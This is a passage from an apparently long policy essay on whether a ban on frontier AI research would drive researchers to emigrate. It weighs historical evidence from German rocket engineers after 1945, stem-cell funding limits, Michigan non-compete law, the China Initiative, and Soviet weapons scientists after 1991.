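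At first the work went well. In August 1947 Gröttrup and several colleagues travelled to Kapustin Yar, a new test range near the Kazakh border, to help with the first Soviet V-2 launches. Between October and December the Soviets fired 12 missiles about 225 kilometres, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)*.

After that the Soviets largely kept the Germans away from hardware. The group on Gorodomlya designed several missiles on paper. The CIA's *USSR Guided Missiles Development* (1954) describes the R-10, an improved V-2 that would carry a one-ton warhead 900 kilometres, and the R-14, which would carry three tons 3,000 kilometres. Most of the work was theoretical, though the Germans tested a few new ideas. In December 1948 Gröttrup told visiting officials that there was no point in continuing with the R-10 unless his team could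 experiment. The officials were satisfied with the design but took no steps to build it.

Korolev had opposed bringing in the Germans. He wanted to build his own team and, Chertok recalled, saw them as potential competitors. Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet engine designer, gave the Germans assigned to him minor jobs such as designing foundations for industrial buildings. Soviet suspicion of foreigners also isolated them. A state that recruits foreign experts may therefore have trouble using them even if its leaders want to, because its own specialists can lose status and control.

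The Germans soon had reasons to hold back as well. For the first two or three years, many believed they would be allowed home if they worked well. But when they finished a project, the ministries gave them a bonus and another project. Some concluded that new ideas would only lengthen their stay. Mick found that after 1949 many leading scientists refused new responsibilities, did only what their contracts required and stopped making suggestions. Their managers could not tell whether a scientist was unwilling to come up with ideas or unable to.

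The Soviets kept their most cooperative recruits longest. When Gröttrup refused to work on an anti-aircraft missile, most of his colleagues also refused. Those who agreed went to a laboratory in Moscow and returned home several years after the last of the less motivated experts. At another institute, thirteen specialists stayed away from work for a week in a dispute over new contracts and went unpunished. But elsewhere, a court sentenced two leaders of a half-day strike to 25 years in prison.

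Mick concludes that high pay and privileges worked better than threats for getting creative work out of people, but his own evidence suggests a limit. The Germans already had high pay, and by 1949 it no longer motivated many of them to produce new ideas. They wanted a date when they could go home. A host country that let recruits leave might have got more from them, though it would have risked losing them to a rival.

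By the early 1950s, isolation had made the Germans' skills outdated, and the Soviet ministries found them expensive. The first group left in 1951, and Gröttrup left in November 1953. But the leading scientists had learned too much about Soviet research, so the ministries held them for one to five years after their projects ended. The last missile specialists left in 1955 according to the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, but the U.S. Department of Defense says a few guidance specialists stayed until at least 1956.

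Until the early 1950s, people who had fled to West Germany were the West's only source on the Soviet missile programme. In 1951 the American armed forces and the CIA set up the Returnee Exploitation Group in Frankfurt to question German scientists who had come back from the Soviet Union. Under an AI ban, a researcher who came home from a secret programme could be just as valuable to inspectors. A government that prosecuted everyone who returned would discourage researchers from coming home, though they would be the people best able to tell it what was happening abroad.

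### What the Germans added to Soviet rocketry

In 1945 the most powerful Soviet rocket engine in use produced 1.5 tons of thrust, while the V-2's engine produced 27. A member of the Soviet air force team that inspected the German sites thought Soviet engineers matched the Germans in theory but were far behind in building working machines. Soviet repression had contributed to the gap. The secret police had arrested the rocket engineers Korolev and Glushko in 1938, and both spent years as prisoners. In 1945 the general in charge of the V-2 work gave Stalin a list of engineers who had been imprisoned, and the government sent both men to Germany.

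Nearly everyone agrees that the Germans helped the Soviets reproduce the V-2. They filled gaps in the captured drawings and bartered food, tobacco and alcohol for parts in the Western zones. The CIA judged in 1954 that the Soviet Union had no known guided missile programme at the end of the war, had mastered the German one by 1948, and had begun phasing the Germans out by 1950. Assembling a working rocket still took far longer than Soviet leaders had hoped, according to War on the Rocks, a defence and security website. The first Soviet-built copy, the R-1, flew in the autumn of 1948 and entered service in 1950.

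It is hard to say how much of this progress came from the German specialists, because the Soviets also obtained equipment and drawings. At one test site they found more than fifty new combustion chambers and fifteen railway cars of undamaged equipment. Mishin tracked down a set of V-2 drawings in Czechoslovakia. With these materials, Korolev's engineers might have copied the missile without the Germans, though presumably more slowly.

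The serious disagreement is about how much the Germans contributed to later Soviet rockets. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and used it to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Willy Ley, a German-born historian of rocketry, wrote in 1968 that the Germans built nothing for the Soviets and introduced no innovations. Chertok likewise saw no German "birth marks" on the R-7. Olaf Przybilski, a historian at the Technical University of Dresden, disagreed. He pointed to a cone-like shape that Gröttrup's team had proposed for several rockets, which resembles that of the R-7 and Korolev's later moon rocket, the N1. Smithsonian magazine takes a middle position, that German ideas influenced Soviet designers and sped up their work.

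The U.S. Department of Defense history gives the Germans the most credit. According to it, they enabled the Soviets to "leap years ahead" of where they would otherwise have been. Yet as far as the Germans knew, the Soviets produced none of the new German designs while the Germans were there. The history attributes the leap to the many problems the Germans had solved on paper and the experience young Soviet engineers had gained by working beside them.

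Each of these sources has weaknesses. Chertok spent his career in the Soviet programme and had reason to stress its independence, and Ley had been a colleague of von Braun. The American history relies heavily on what the Germans knew. They could describe the work they had handed over, but the Soviets had isolated them, so they often didn't know what happened to it. The resemblance Przybilski noted is suggestive, though two teams working on the same problem could arrive at a similar shape. Korolev's engineers had also begun work on a longer-range missile, the R-2, in early 1946, before Gröttrup's team submitted about 150 proposals for improving the V-2 later that year. The Soviets accepted half of those proposals. German influence is therefore plausible, but nobody can say how many years, if any, it saved the Soviet programme.

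There is much better evidence that the Germans transferred an existing design to the Soviets than that they gave them new ones. Even reluctant specialists could explain how a V-2 fitted together, but they were much less useful for inventing its successors, partly because they held back and partly because the Soviets shut them out.

A state some years behind the leading AI companies would likewise want people who could show it how to train a model those companies had already built, and it might learn this from recruits it neither trusted nor treated well. The Germans' skills became outdated because rocketry advanced without them. AI researchers' knowledge might stay useful for longer, because if a ban stopped progress among its members, the methods used for their last frontier models would remain worth copying.

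German recruits were probably most useful to the Soviet Union in fields where it had the fewest specialists of its own. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* describes a shortage of scientists and facilities that the Soviets tried to fill with Germans, some of them volunteers. According to the Hoover Institution, the historian Norman Naimark takes a similar view, that all the Allies competed for German scientists but the Soviets were particularly dependent on German know-how. The Soviet Union could do without its Germans after a few years, however, because it had engineers who could learn from them. In a state with no such engineers, recruits might have had to stay much longer and might have achieved less.

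### What the United States gained

In 1946, according to Mick, the rocket researchers in the Soviet zone had better working conditions than the Germans in the United States, and Gröttrup had more say over his work than von Braun did. The American government wanted the Germans' knowledge but had no programme for using it. For several years von Braun's group helped the army fire captured V-2s in New Mexico.

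In 1950 the army moved the team to Huntsville, Alabama, to build missiles. One of these, the Redstone, was the basis for the rocket that launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, in January 1958. In 1960 most of the team transferred to the civilian space agency, NASA, where von Braun directed the development of the Saturn V. Another Peenemünde engineer, Kurt Debus, ran launch operations for the Apollo moon programme.

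| | Von Braun's team | Gröttrup's team |
|---|---|---|
| How they came | Surrendered, then signed contracts | Took jobs in Germany, then were deported |
| Main work | Building and flying missiles | Copying the V-2, then mostly paper designs |
| Place in the host's programme | Led major projects | Isolated, then excluded |
| Long-term prospects | Citizenship and senior posts | Return to Germany at an unknown date |
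| Main results | Redstone, Explorer 1, Saturn V | A faster Soviet copy of the V-2; later influence disputed |

The comparison favours voluntary recruitment, but other differences between the groups could also explain the result. Von Braun's group was more senior from the start, and NASA had far more money in the 1960s than the engineers on Gorodomlya ever received.

The United States recruited the better German specialists, but the Soviet Union was the first to announce an intercontinental missile, in 1957. Korolev's own engineers designed that missile, the R-7, and an American company developed the first American one, the Atlas, largely without von Braun's team. After the Soviet announcement, a NATO official reportedly exclaimed, "We captured the wrong Germans," wrongly assuming that a country's success in rocketry depended on its German recruits. Both states would probably have acquired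 long-range missiles eventually without recruiting anyone from Peenemünde.

An AI ban would still need to account for researchers who leave. The German specialists mostly affected timing, which a ban is meant to control. If a ban were supposed to give researchers ten years to work out how to make AI safe, recruits who saved a foreign programme three years would use up a good part of that time, even if the programme would eventually have succeeded without them.

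### What an AI ban would share with 1945

The German case is a poor guide to how many AI researchers would leave. Under the decision rule introduced earlier, pay at home and permitted work were both worth very little to a German rocket engineer in 1945, because the economy had collapsed and the Allies had banned military research. Even a modest foreign offer could look good. An AI researcher under a ban would probably have savings and a choice of lawful jobs, and her family would have enough food. She might still leave, but she would give up much more.

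Germany also had no government that could bid for its own experts or protect them. Four foreign armies occupied the country, and a specialist's future depended heavily on which arrived first. Soviet troops could deport 2,300 experts because they already controlled the areas where the experts lived. A state outside an AI ban could not do this in California or Beijing. The ban's members would also know its start date in advance and could have job offers ready on the first day, whereas the Joint Chiefs did not set up Overcast until ten weeks after the German surrender.

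The attitudes of some of the Germans are more troubling for a ban. Mick describes scientists who would work for any state that let them pursue their projects. One specialist told Soviet trade union officials that he did not care which country he worked in, or whether the work was military, as long as he had a job and an income. Mick traces the experts' readiness to serve Hitler partly to the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles restricted military research and many engineers had no work. Most of those who had lived through that time stayed in Germany, and when a German government decided to rearm, it had people eager to help. A country that withdrew from an AI ban might likewise find its former researchers ready to resume their work.

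Others preferred staying in Germany to working on rockets. Gröttrup turned down the United States in 1945 and again after he returned from the Soviet Union. He settled in West Germany and left rocketry for a successful career in electronics, where he invented an early form of the smart card. Some of his contemporaries chose to go abroad, to Argentina and India and later to Egypt. No army moved them, so their decisions are closer to the one an AI researcher would face under a ban.

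## Whether restrictions themselves make experts leave

Kurt Tank, chief designer at the German aircraft maker Focke-Wulf, chose to move to Argentina with dozens of colleagues, and later to India, after the occupying powers banned most of his line of work in Germany. The ban may not have been why he left, because some experts always leave. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) documents how common this is even in a country that scientists find attractive. If a tenth of a country's AI researchers left in the five years after a ban, the ban might have caused all of those departures or none of them. To find out, one needs a comparison group of similar people whom the restriction did not affect.

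### Aircraft engineers in occupied Germany

In April 1946 the Allied Control Council (1946), through which the four occupying powers governed Germany, enacted Law No. 25 to prohibit military research and direct other research "along peaceful lines". The law sorted research much as MIRI's draft treaty does. It banned applied research on the subjects in Schedule A, which began with nuclear physics, aerodynamics, and aircraft structures and engines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Applied Science Restricted In Germany* (1946) also lists rocket propulsion, gas turbines and the remote control of aircraft. For subjects on Schedule B, researchers needed written permission from the commander of their occupation zone. Violators faced prison, hard labour or, in serious cases, death.

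The law still allowed institutes to do fundamental research on Schedule A subjects if they first notified the zone commander and described what it might lead to. The Allied Control Council also stated that past weapons work was not in itself a reason to dismiss anyone. An airflow theorist could therefore have stayed in Germany and kept working, but Tank designed and tested aeroplanes, which the law counted as applied research.

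Even so, the law probably explains little of Tank's decision to leave. Focke-Wulf had stopped building aircraft when Germany surrendered, a year before the law, and no German air force or airline remained to buy any. Tank negotiated with the British and with Soviet and Chinese Nationalist representatives before he accepted Argentina's offer and travelled there under a false name. Argentina wanted a jet fighter and would let him keep much of his team, which would have attracted him even without Schedule A. His group's fighter, the Pulqui II, first flew in 1950.

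The restrictions do more to explain why Tank stayed away. The Federal Register (1949), the US government's official journal, lists civil aviation and disarmament-related research among the powers the Allies still reserved in Germany that year. In 1955, a coup removed Argentina's president, Juan Perón, who had been the patron of Tank's project. West Germany was only just regaining the right to build aircraft. Tank went to India and led the design of another jet fighter, the HF-24 Marut.

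A fair test of Law No. 25 would compare German aircraft engineers with a group such as German railway engineers, who lived in the same ruined country but could legally do their usual work. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many of Argentina's recruits would have stayed at home if the law had not existed.

### Limits on stem-cell funding

The United States restricted research on human embryonic stem cells in much better economic conditions. These cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, but scientists usually have to destroy an embryo to obtain them. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. This was much milder than a ban because scientists could still use private money to work on new lines, but the federal government paid for most basic biomedical research at universities.

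Many people feared an exodus largely because Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem-cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain at about the time Bush announced his stem-cell policy. But Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, points out that Pedersen had decided to leave before the policy existed and had cited political uncertainty about his research. A government that debated an AI ban for two years might also lose some researchers before it had restricted anyone, and a study that began on the day of the ban would miss them.

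In 2005 Levine surveyed 365 stem-cell scientists and, a few months later, 1,029 biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. He asked how likely they were to leave their institution in the next three or four years. Among those who ran their own laboratories, 34 percent of the stem-cell scientists thought it likely, compared with 21 percent of the others. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, who were due to move soon anyway, 73 percent of the stem-cell scientists and 79 percent of the others thought so.

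The 13-point gap between laboratory heads could reflect something else about stem-cell research, such as its newness. To address this, Levine used differences among the states, some of which had passed their own restrictions. He estimated that stem-cell scientists in restrictive states were more likely to move by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, after allowing for anything that affected all biologists in those states or all stem-cell scientists everywhere. Once he had allowed for state policy, working on stem cells made no statistically significant difference by itself. The federal limit applied in every state, so if it had been pushing many people out, that difference would probably have been significant.

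The scientists were also attracted mostly to places within the United States. California's voters had approved $3 billion for the field in 2004, and scientists working with embryonic cells were far more likely than other biologists to rank California among their three favourite states. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?*, which summarises a related study by Levine, reports that stem-cell scientists were also more likely than their colleagues to have received job offers, especially from overseas. Some of their willingness to move may therefore have come from recruiters who saw the American policy as an opportunity.

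These answers are about the future, and the actual response was mild. Research did shift towards supportive states, but the laws had only a minor effect on where scientists chose to live. American output in the field lagged for two or three years and then recovered, partly because scientists worked with partners abroad. An AI ban would prohibit that kind of collaboration, and no state in the country could support the research as California did, so a researcher who wanted to continue would have fewer ways to do so without emigrating.

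### Michigan's accidental experiment

The best evidence on whether experts actually move comes from a change in Michigan employment law that lawmakers seem to have made by mistake. A non-compete agreement forbids an employee to join or start a rival firm, usually for one or two years after she leaves. Michigan had refused to enforce such agreements since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the statute on non-competes along with a number of other old laws. Lawyers noticed the change soon afterwards. Many firms had probably kept the clauses in their contracts while they were unenforceable, and these became enforceable at once.

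Nobody had planned the change, so inventors had no reason to move in anticipation of it. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) treated it as a natural experiment, an event that imposes a policy on some people and not on others like them. They tracked inventors from 1975 to 1996 using the names, employers and addresses on successive patents. They counted an inventor as having left if her next patent listed a different employer and an address in a state that did not enforce non-competes. They compared these inventors with inventors in ten states, including California, that did not enforce non-competes at any time in that period. They matched the two groups on factors such as how often inventors patented and how much of their work was for the car industry.

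In Michigan, the share of patents that revealed a move of this kind rose from 0.24 percent before the new law to 0.32 percent after it. In the comparison states, it fell from 0.20 to 0.13 percent. If Michigan's rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 0.16 percent, so the law seems to have roughly doubled it. The effect was small in absolute terms, about 16 extra moves for every 10,000 patents.

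Marx and colleagues found that inventors' moves from Michigan to states that didn't enforce non-compete agreements rose, while moves to states that enforced them fell. Michigan's struggling car industry might also have driven inventors out, but a general exodus should have increased moves to both groups of states. The result held when they left out California, and again when they left out Michigan's declining industries. They found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if neighbouring Ohio had changed its law, or as if Michigan had done so a year earlier or later.

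The reported effect was also stronger among the better inventors, which would be a problem for a ban. For inventors whose patents were often cited by others, the increase relative to the comparison states was 187 percent, against 46 percent for the rest. But most of that gap appeared because the rate for highly cited inventors dropped sharply in the other states. In Michigan, their rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.31 percent. The pattern for inventors with many collaborators is more convincing. Their rate in Michigan rose from 0.21 to 0.51 percent, while the rate for those with few collaborators fell slightly.

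These people could leave easily. Marx and colleagues describe an engineer in New York whose former employer threatened him with legal action when he joined a competitor. The competitor gave him the job at its California office, where the courts would not enforce his old contract. He kept his profession, his language and his new employer. In the decision rule's terms, moving costs were low, and moving to California reduced the expected penalty to almost nothing.

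An AI researcher leaving San Francisco for a distant state outside a ban would find the move much harder than someone leaving Michigan for another US state. But a European Union country that banned frontier research while its neighbours allowed it would be in nearly the same position as Michigan. The result also suggests that milder measures could drive researchers away. As an alternative to Chinese-style controls, Yen suggests a waiting period before researchers may join certain employers. This works like a non-compete, so if only the home country enforces it, researchers have a reason to look for work elsewhere.

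### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a founder of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was personally targeted, first with suspicion and then with detention. In 1945 he had gone to Germany to interview von Braun and other rocket engineers, and in 1949 he applied for American citizenship, according to a history textbook from Macmillan. A year later the FBI accused him of having been a communist, and the government withdrew his security clearance. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, writes that he was furious and decided to go back to China.

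Immigration officers then arrested him as he was about to leave and held him for two weeks. According to Seton Hall University, defence officials wanted to keep his knowledge out of communist hands, while the immigration authorities wanted to deport him. For five years he could not leave Los Angeles, and the FBI tapped his phone and opened his mail, though he continued to teach at Caltech. In 1955 the United States let him go in exchange for 11 American prisoners, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

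Qian had already decided to leave before he was detained, so detention cannot have given him the idea. Suspicion is the more likely cause, since he had applied for citizenship only about a year before he tried to emigrate. Detention kept a leading rocket expert out of China for five years, without access to secret American work. Five years would be a substantial delay for a ban meant to gain a decade. But officials needed to detain him only because their colleagues had given him a reason to leave. Detention may also have made him more useful to China. His former mentor Theodore von Kármán recalled in *Dr. Tsien of Red China* that Qian left bitter at his treatment.

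Another explanation is that the new Chinese government was recruiting. *Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) provides a rough comparison group of 1,165 Chinese who earned American doctorates in science, mathematics or engineering between 1945 and 1958. About 30 percent of them (345 people) went back to China, so Qian's choice was fairly common even among people the FBI had never accused of anything.

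Fu and colleagues then found that among the factors that made return more likely was an association of Chinese scientists in America, which underground members of the Communist Party had founded to encourage people to go home. Each additional member near a graduate's university raised the chance that the graduate would return in a given year by 0.3 percentage points, and members in the graduate's own field had more than four times the effect of other members. This recruitment mattered more than the anti-communist investigations of the period. However, the researchers measured investigations by whether a congressional committee had called in anyone from the same university, which reflects a general climate of suspicion and would miss the effect of being accused personally. Most people who are accused might still leave, even if a hostile climate alone drives out few.

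The same history gives some evidence on exit controls. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States barred Chinese students of science and engineering from returning to mainland China. When it lifted the ban in late 1954, a second wave of them left. Many had evidently kept their plans to return for up to four years. Others may have married, found good jobs and given up the idea, but the total of 345 doesn't show how many.

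### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. In practice it mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin who had failed to disclose links with Chinese institutions in federal grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academics were openly investigated and that prosecutors charged two dozen of them. One was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His research group broke up after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

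The initiative did not forbid any research or stop anyone from travelling. If it drove out many people besides those under investigation, it did so through fear. To look for such an effect, Xie and colleagues used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from one abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published results by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75 percent increase after 2018. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent.

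Departures had been rising long before 2018, though, because China was offering more money and better laboratories. By a rough calculation, the initiative accounts for at most about 800 of the departures in 2021. If the 75 percent increase ran from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 people left in 2018, and departures had been growing by 6 to 7 percent a year. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than did. That difference also includes people who left because of the pandemic, anti-Asian hostility or still better Chinese offers. Xie and colleagues call the number who returned to China "very small" relative to all Chinese-American scientists and engineers.

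*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses online CVs to compare science graduates with Chinese names to other graduates of the same American universities' science programmes, before and after relations between the United States and China worsened in 2016. Both groups had followed similar trends until then. Afterwards, graduates with Chinese names became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job in the United States, where about 85 percent of all graduates in the sample stayed. The estimate covers the whole deterioration in relations, not just the China Initiative.

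The effect was proportionally larger on prospective students. Chinese-named students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme, a fall of about 15 percent, and the drop was bigger among those from top universities. Those who went elsewhere mostly chose other English-speaking countries, and Chinese-named students were no more likely to enrol in China. Moves to other English-speaking countries also account for roughly a quarter of the fall in graduates staying in the United States.

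Most scientists who were afraid stayed but changed their work. Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese-named scientists in the United States published 2 to 6 percent less than similar colleagues after 2016, and were 7 percent more likely to stop publishing altogether. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* describes researchers who avoided new projects with Chinese institutions after the National Institutes of Health began investigating such links. This hurt American science. A government enforcing an AI ban would count it as a success if people building forbidden systems stopped publishing, but as a loss if people working on medical AI or safety did.

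There is less evidence about AI itself, but it is reassuring. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 had gone elsewhere. That is close to the long-run rate for Chinese scientists with American doctorates, about 90 percent of whom have stayed. Those six years included most of the China Initiative, visa trouble, a pandemic and the rise of a Chinese AI industry that could offer comparable work.

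Ten departures can still matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, founded Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K2, and two others took leading positions at large Chinese technology companies. But without a measure of how many would have left in a calmer period, nobody can say whether American suspicion drove away all ten or none. Yang may have had ample reason anyway to go home and start a company in a booming market.

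### Intentions and actual moves

Surveys suggest much larger effects than records of where people live do. Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people were probably more likely to respond, so the results may exaggerate the harm.

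A more recent survey has the same problem. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports a survey of 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine, conducted in March 2025, soon after the Trump administration began to change science funding. Seventy-two percent thought they were likely to stay in the United States, and 93 percent said they would have thought so six months earlier. People upset by the news may remember having been more settled than they were.

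The researchers could check respondents' memories for bias on one question. About a quarter of respondents had rated their satisfaction with doing a doctorate before the end of 2024, and their later recollections showed no sign of bias. They had not answered the question about staying in the country at that time, so its baseline remains untested. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.*, the team contacted more than 13,000 people, so only about 7 percent replied. Raffaella Sadun, one of the three researchers, said that people don't always follow through on intentions to stay or leave.

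It is hard to measure how far stated intentions overstate actual moves, because nobody has yet reported where those 916 people went. The closest comparison is between their 21-point fall and the 3.6-point fall that Flynn and colleagues found in first jobs actually taken. The two groups differ in field, nationality and reason for worry, so the six-to-one ratio is only suggestive. In *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds*, McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong counted at least 85 scientists who left American posts for Chinese institutions in 2024 and 2025, including more than half a dozen AI experts. But their count for 2025 was incomplete, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many such scientists stayed, or left in earlier years.

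Stated intentions predict behavior better when people are about to act on them. Between 2005 and 2015, about 87 percent of Chinese students completing science and engineering doctorates in the United States said they would stay. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports actual five-year stay rates of above 90 percent for those who graduated in the early 2000s and about 83 percent for recent graduates. A survey of AI researchers would therefore be more informative if it asked whether they had applied for a foreign job or received an offer, rather than whether they had considered leaving.

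### Which restrictions had the largest effect

| What the state restricted | Comparison group | Result | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: Law No. 25 | None | Unknown | Argentina, then India, for Tank |
| Topic: stem-cell funding | Other biomedical laboratory heads | 34% against 21% thought a move likely | Mainly permissive American states |
| Employer: Michigan non-competes | Inventors in ten other states | Moves about doubled, from a very low rate | States that did not enforce |
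| Person: Qian Xuesen | None for the accusation | One departure, delayed five years | China |
| Group: scientists of Chinese origin | Graduates without Chinese names | 3.6 points fewer took a first job in the US | Partly other English-speaking countries |

Where researchers measured real moves against a comparison group, the restriction on employers had the largest proportional effect. Suspicion of an ethnic group had the largest effect in percentage points, and probably in number of people. A ban on AI research would be a topic restriction, the type with the weakest record. Qian's case suggests that accusing a person could have the strongest effect of all, but it is a single case, and writers remember it because he became so important.

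On the first crux, the evidence favours a position between Belrose and MIRI. Restrictions do cause some extra departures, but in the well-measured cases most people stayed. Those restrictions were all far milder than a ban, however. Michigan's inventors could return to their speciality in a year or two, stem-cell scientists could find other funding, and scientists of Chinese origin could continue their research. An AI ban would prohibit the work itself throughout the country. Only Law No. 25 did anything similar, in a country where nearly everything else had collapsed as well.

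How officials enforce a ban may matter as much as what it forbids. MIRI's proposal would single people out by expertise, but an American agency looking for likely defectors might well concentrate on researchers born in China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 27 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. If China were outside the ban, this focus would put the most pressure on the people who could most easily find similar work there.

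Better data would settle much of this. Researchers could start now to record each year where the 2,708 named contributors to frontier models live, who employs them, including remotely, and whether they still do frontier work. When a government next restricts some of them, the others would serve as a comparison group. China's new travel restrictions on AI staff could be a first test, since they seem to cover only some companies' employees. Researchers should also begin counting before a restriction takes effect, or they will miss people like Pedersen.

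A government could tell quickly whether a ban was making researchers leave if it looked at the whole workforce. Thirteen of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample left in six years, or about 2 percent a year. At that rate, about 100 of 5,000 researchers would leave in a normal year, and if a ban doubled that number, the increase would be too large to be chance. Among the 150 or so people who could lead a frontier project, about 3 would leave in a normal year. Chance alone would raise that to 6 or more about one year in twelve, so if six left after a ban, the government would have to ask them why.

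## Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, many designers of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons kept their posts but lost most of their pay. Several hostile governments wanted their skills, and leaving the country had become much easier. An AI ban would also leave experts with dangerous skills and little to do. The Soviet case is the best documented example of where such experts go and whether grants can persuade them to stay.

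### The collapse in funding

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, which summarises a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Weapons specialists were very vulnerable to cuts. Dezhina and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, estimate that about three-quarters of research and development had been related to defence, which the new government wanted to shrink. By 1998, employment in Russian research had fallen to 44 percent of its 1990 level.

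Scientists who stayed earned very little. Scientific pay ranked tenth among eleven branches of the economy, ahead of only culture and the arts. The economist Ina Ganguli interviewed scientists from several former Soviet republics, and her paper *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) mentions salaries as low as $7 a month, when the average Russian wage was about $26. Newspapers reported hunger strikes and suicides among researchers.

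Pay at home had fallen almost to nothing for some Soviet weapons scientists, and open borders had made it easier to leave. Western governments feared that weapons experts would sell what they knew to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists, perhaps without emigrating.

### Where the emigrants went

Most of the scientists who emigrated went to Germany, Israel or the United States. Dezhina and Graham write that Germany and Israel took about 80 percent of emigrants in the first wave, which began in the late 1980s and included many people leaving for ethnic reasons. Many of them later moved to the United States. In 1992 and 1993, when the outflow was heaviest, the main destinations were still Germany, Israel and the United States, in that order. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (Ganguli 2014) cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United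 States during the 1990s.

Nobody knows how many left in total. For 1993 to 1996, Dezhina and Graham found estimates ranging from 7,000 to 40,000. One difficulty is deciding whom to count. In 1997 and 1998, about 1,000 researchers a year left for good, but another 4,000 to 5,000 a year were working abroad on contracts. Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, calls the estimates "almost meaningless" because they vary so much. She used the addresses on scientific papers instead and found 809 Russian scientists who began publishing from the United States between 1992 and 2002. That is far below the census figure, but her method misses anyone who stopped publishing, and Dezhina and Graham report that only 20 to 40 percent of those who emigrated in 1992 and 1993 stayed in science.

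*Who Leaves and Who Stays*, Ganguli's study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that those who emigrated came from the upper part of the productivity range. They were also younger than those who stayed, more often men, and more likely to come from Moscow. If the same were true under an AI ban, a government could lose a small share of its researchers but a much larger share of its best ones.

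Far more Russian scientists left the profession than emigrated. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for every scientist who emigrated in 1992 and 1993, ten moved to another part of the Russian economy. This was a serious loss for Russian science, but there was no longer much reason to worry that those who had left science would help spread weapons.

These figures are mildly reassuring about where experts go, but they cover scientists in general, and weapons designers in closed cities had fewer foreign contacts and more secrets to keep. The emigrants could also continue their research in Germany or the United States. If those countries joined an AI ban, a researcher who insisted on building frontier models could not legally do so in either, so states outside the ban would face less competition for her.

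### Missile specialists bound for North Korea

In the best-known attempt to recruit Soviet weapons experts, North Korea offered missile specialists from the Makeyev design bureau in the Urals many times what they earned at home. The bureau had designed most of the missiles carried by Soviet submarines. In late 1992, Russian security officers stopped a group of the specialists and their families, about 60 people in all, at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea and sent them back.

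The Russian state used force to stop these missile workers from leaving, which it could do because its security service still watched them. Western grants did not keep them in Russia, since the main grant programme did not start work until 1994. The case therefore supports government control of departures more than paying people to stay. It also suggests that recruiters can act quickly, since the Soviet Union had been gone for less than a year.

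A foiled attempt is more likely to become public than a successful one, so the case doesn't show that the controls generally worked. North Korea later built the Musudan missile, which closely resembles the R-27, a submarine missile from the same bureau. Engineers may have reached North Korea by another route, or North Korea may have bought drawings or parts. Most of the Musudan's test launches in 2016 failed, so any help North Korea received did not give it a reliable weapon.

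### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

Vyacheslav Danilenko worked for almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, a secret nuclear weapons laboratory in the Urals. He specialised in explosions that compress an object from all sides. In one type of nuclear bomb, explosives around a core of uranium or plutonium must go off almost simultaneously over the whole surface so that the shock squeezes the core evenly. Explosions can also turn carbon into tiny diamonds, which industry uses for grinding and polishing. Danilenko helped develop this technique in the 1960s, so he had expertise he could sell when the Cold War ended.

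In 1995, while looking for work, Danilenko contacted the Iranian embassy and offered to help Iran make nanodiamonds, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the American government. Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, who ran Iran's Physics Research Centre, hired him. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, links that centre to an undeclared nuclear programme. Danilenko worked in Iran from 1996 until 2001 or 2002.

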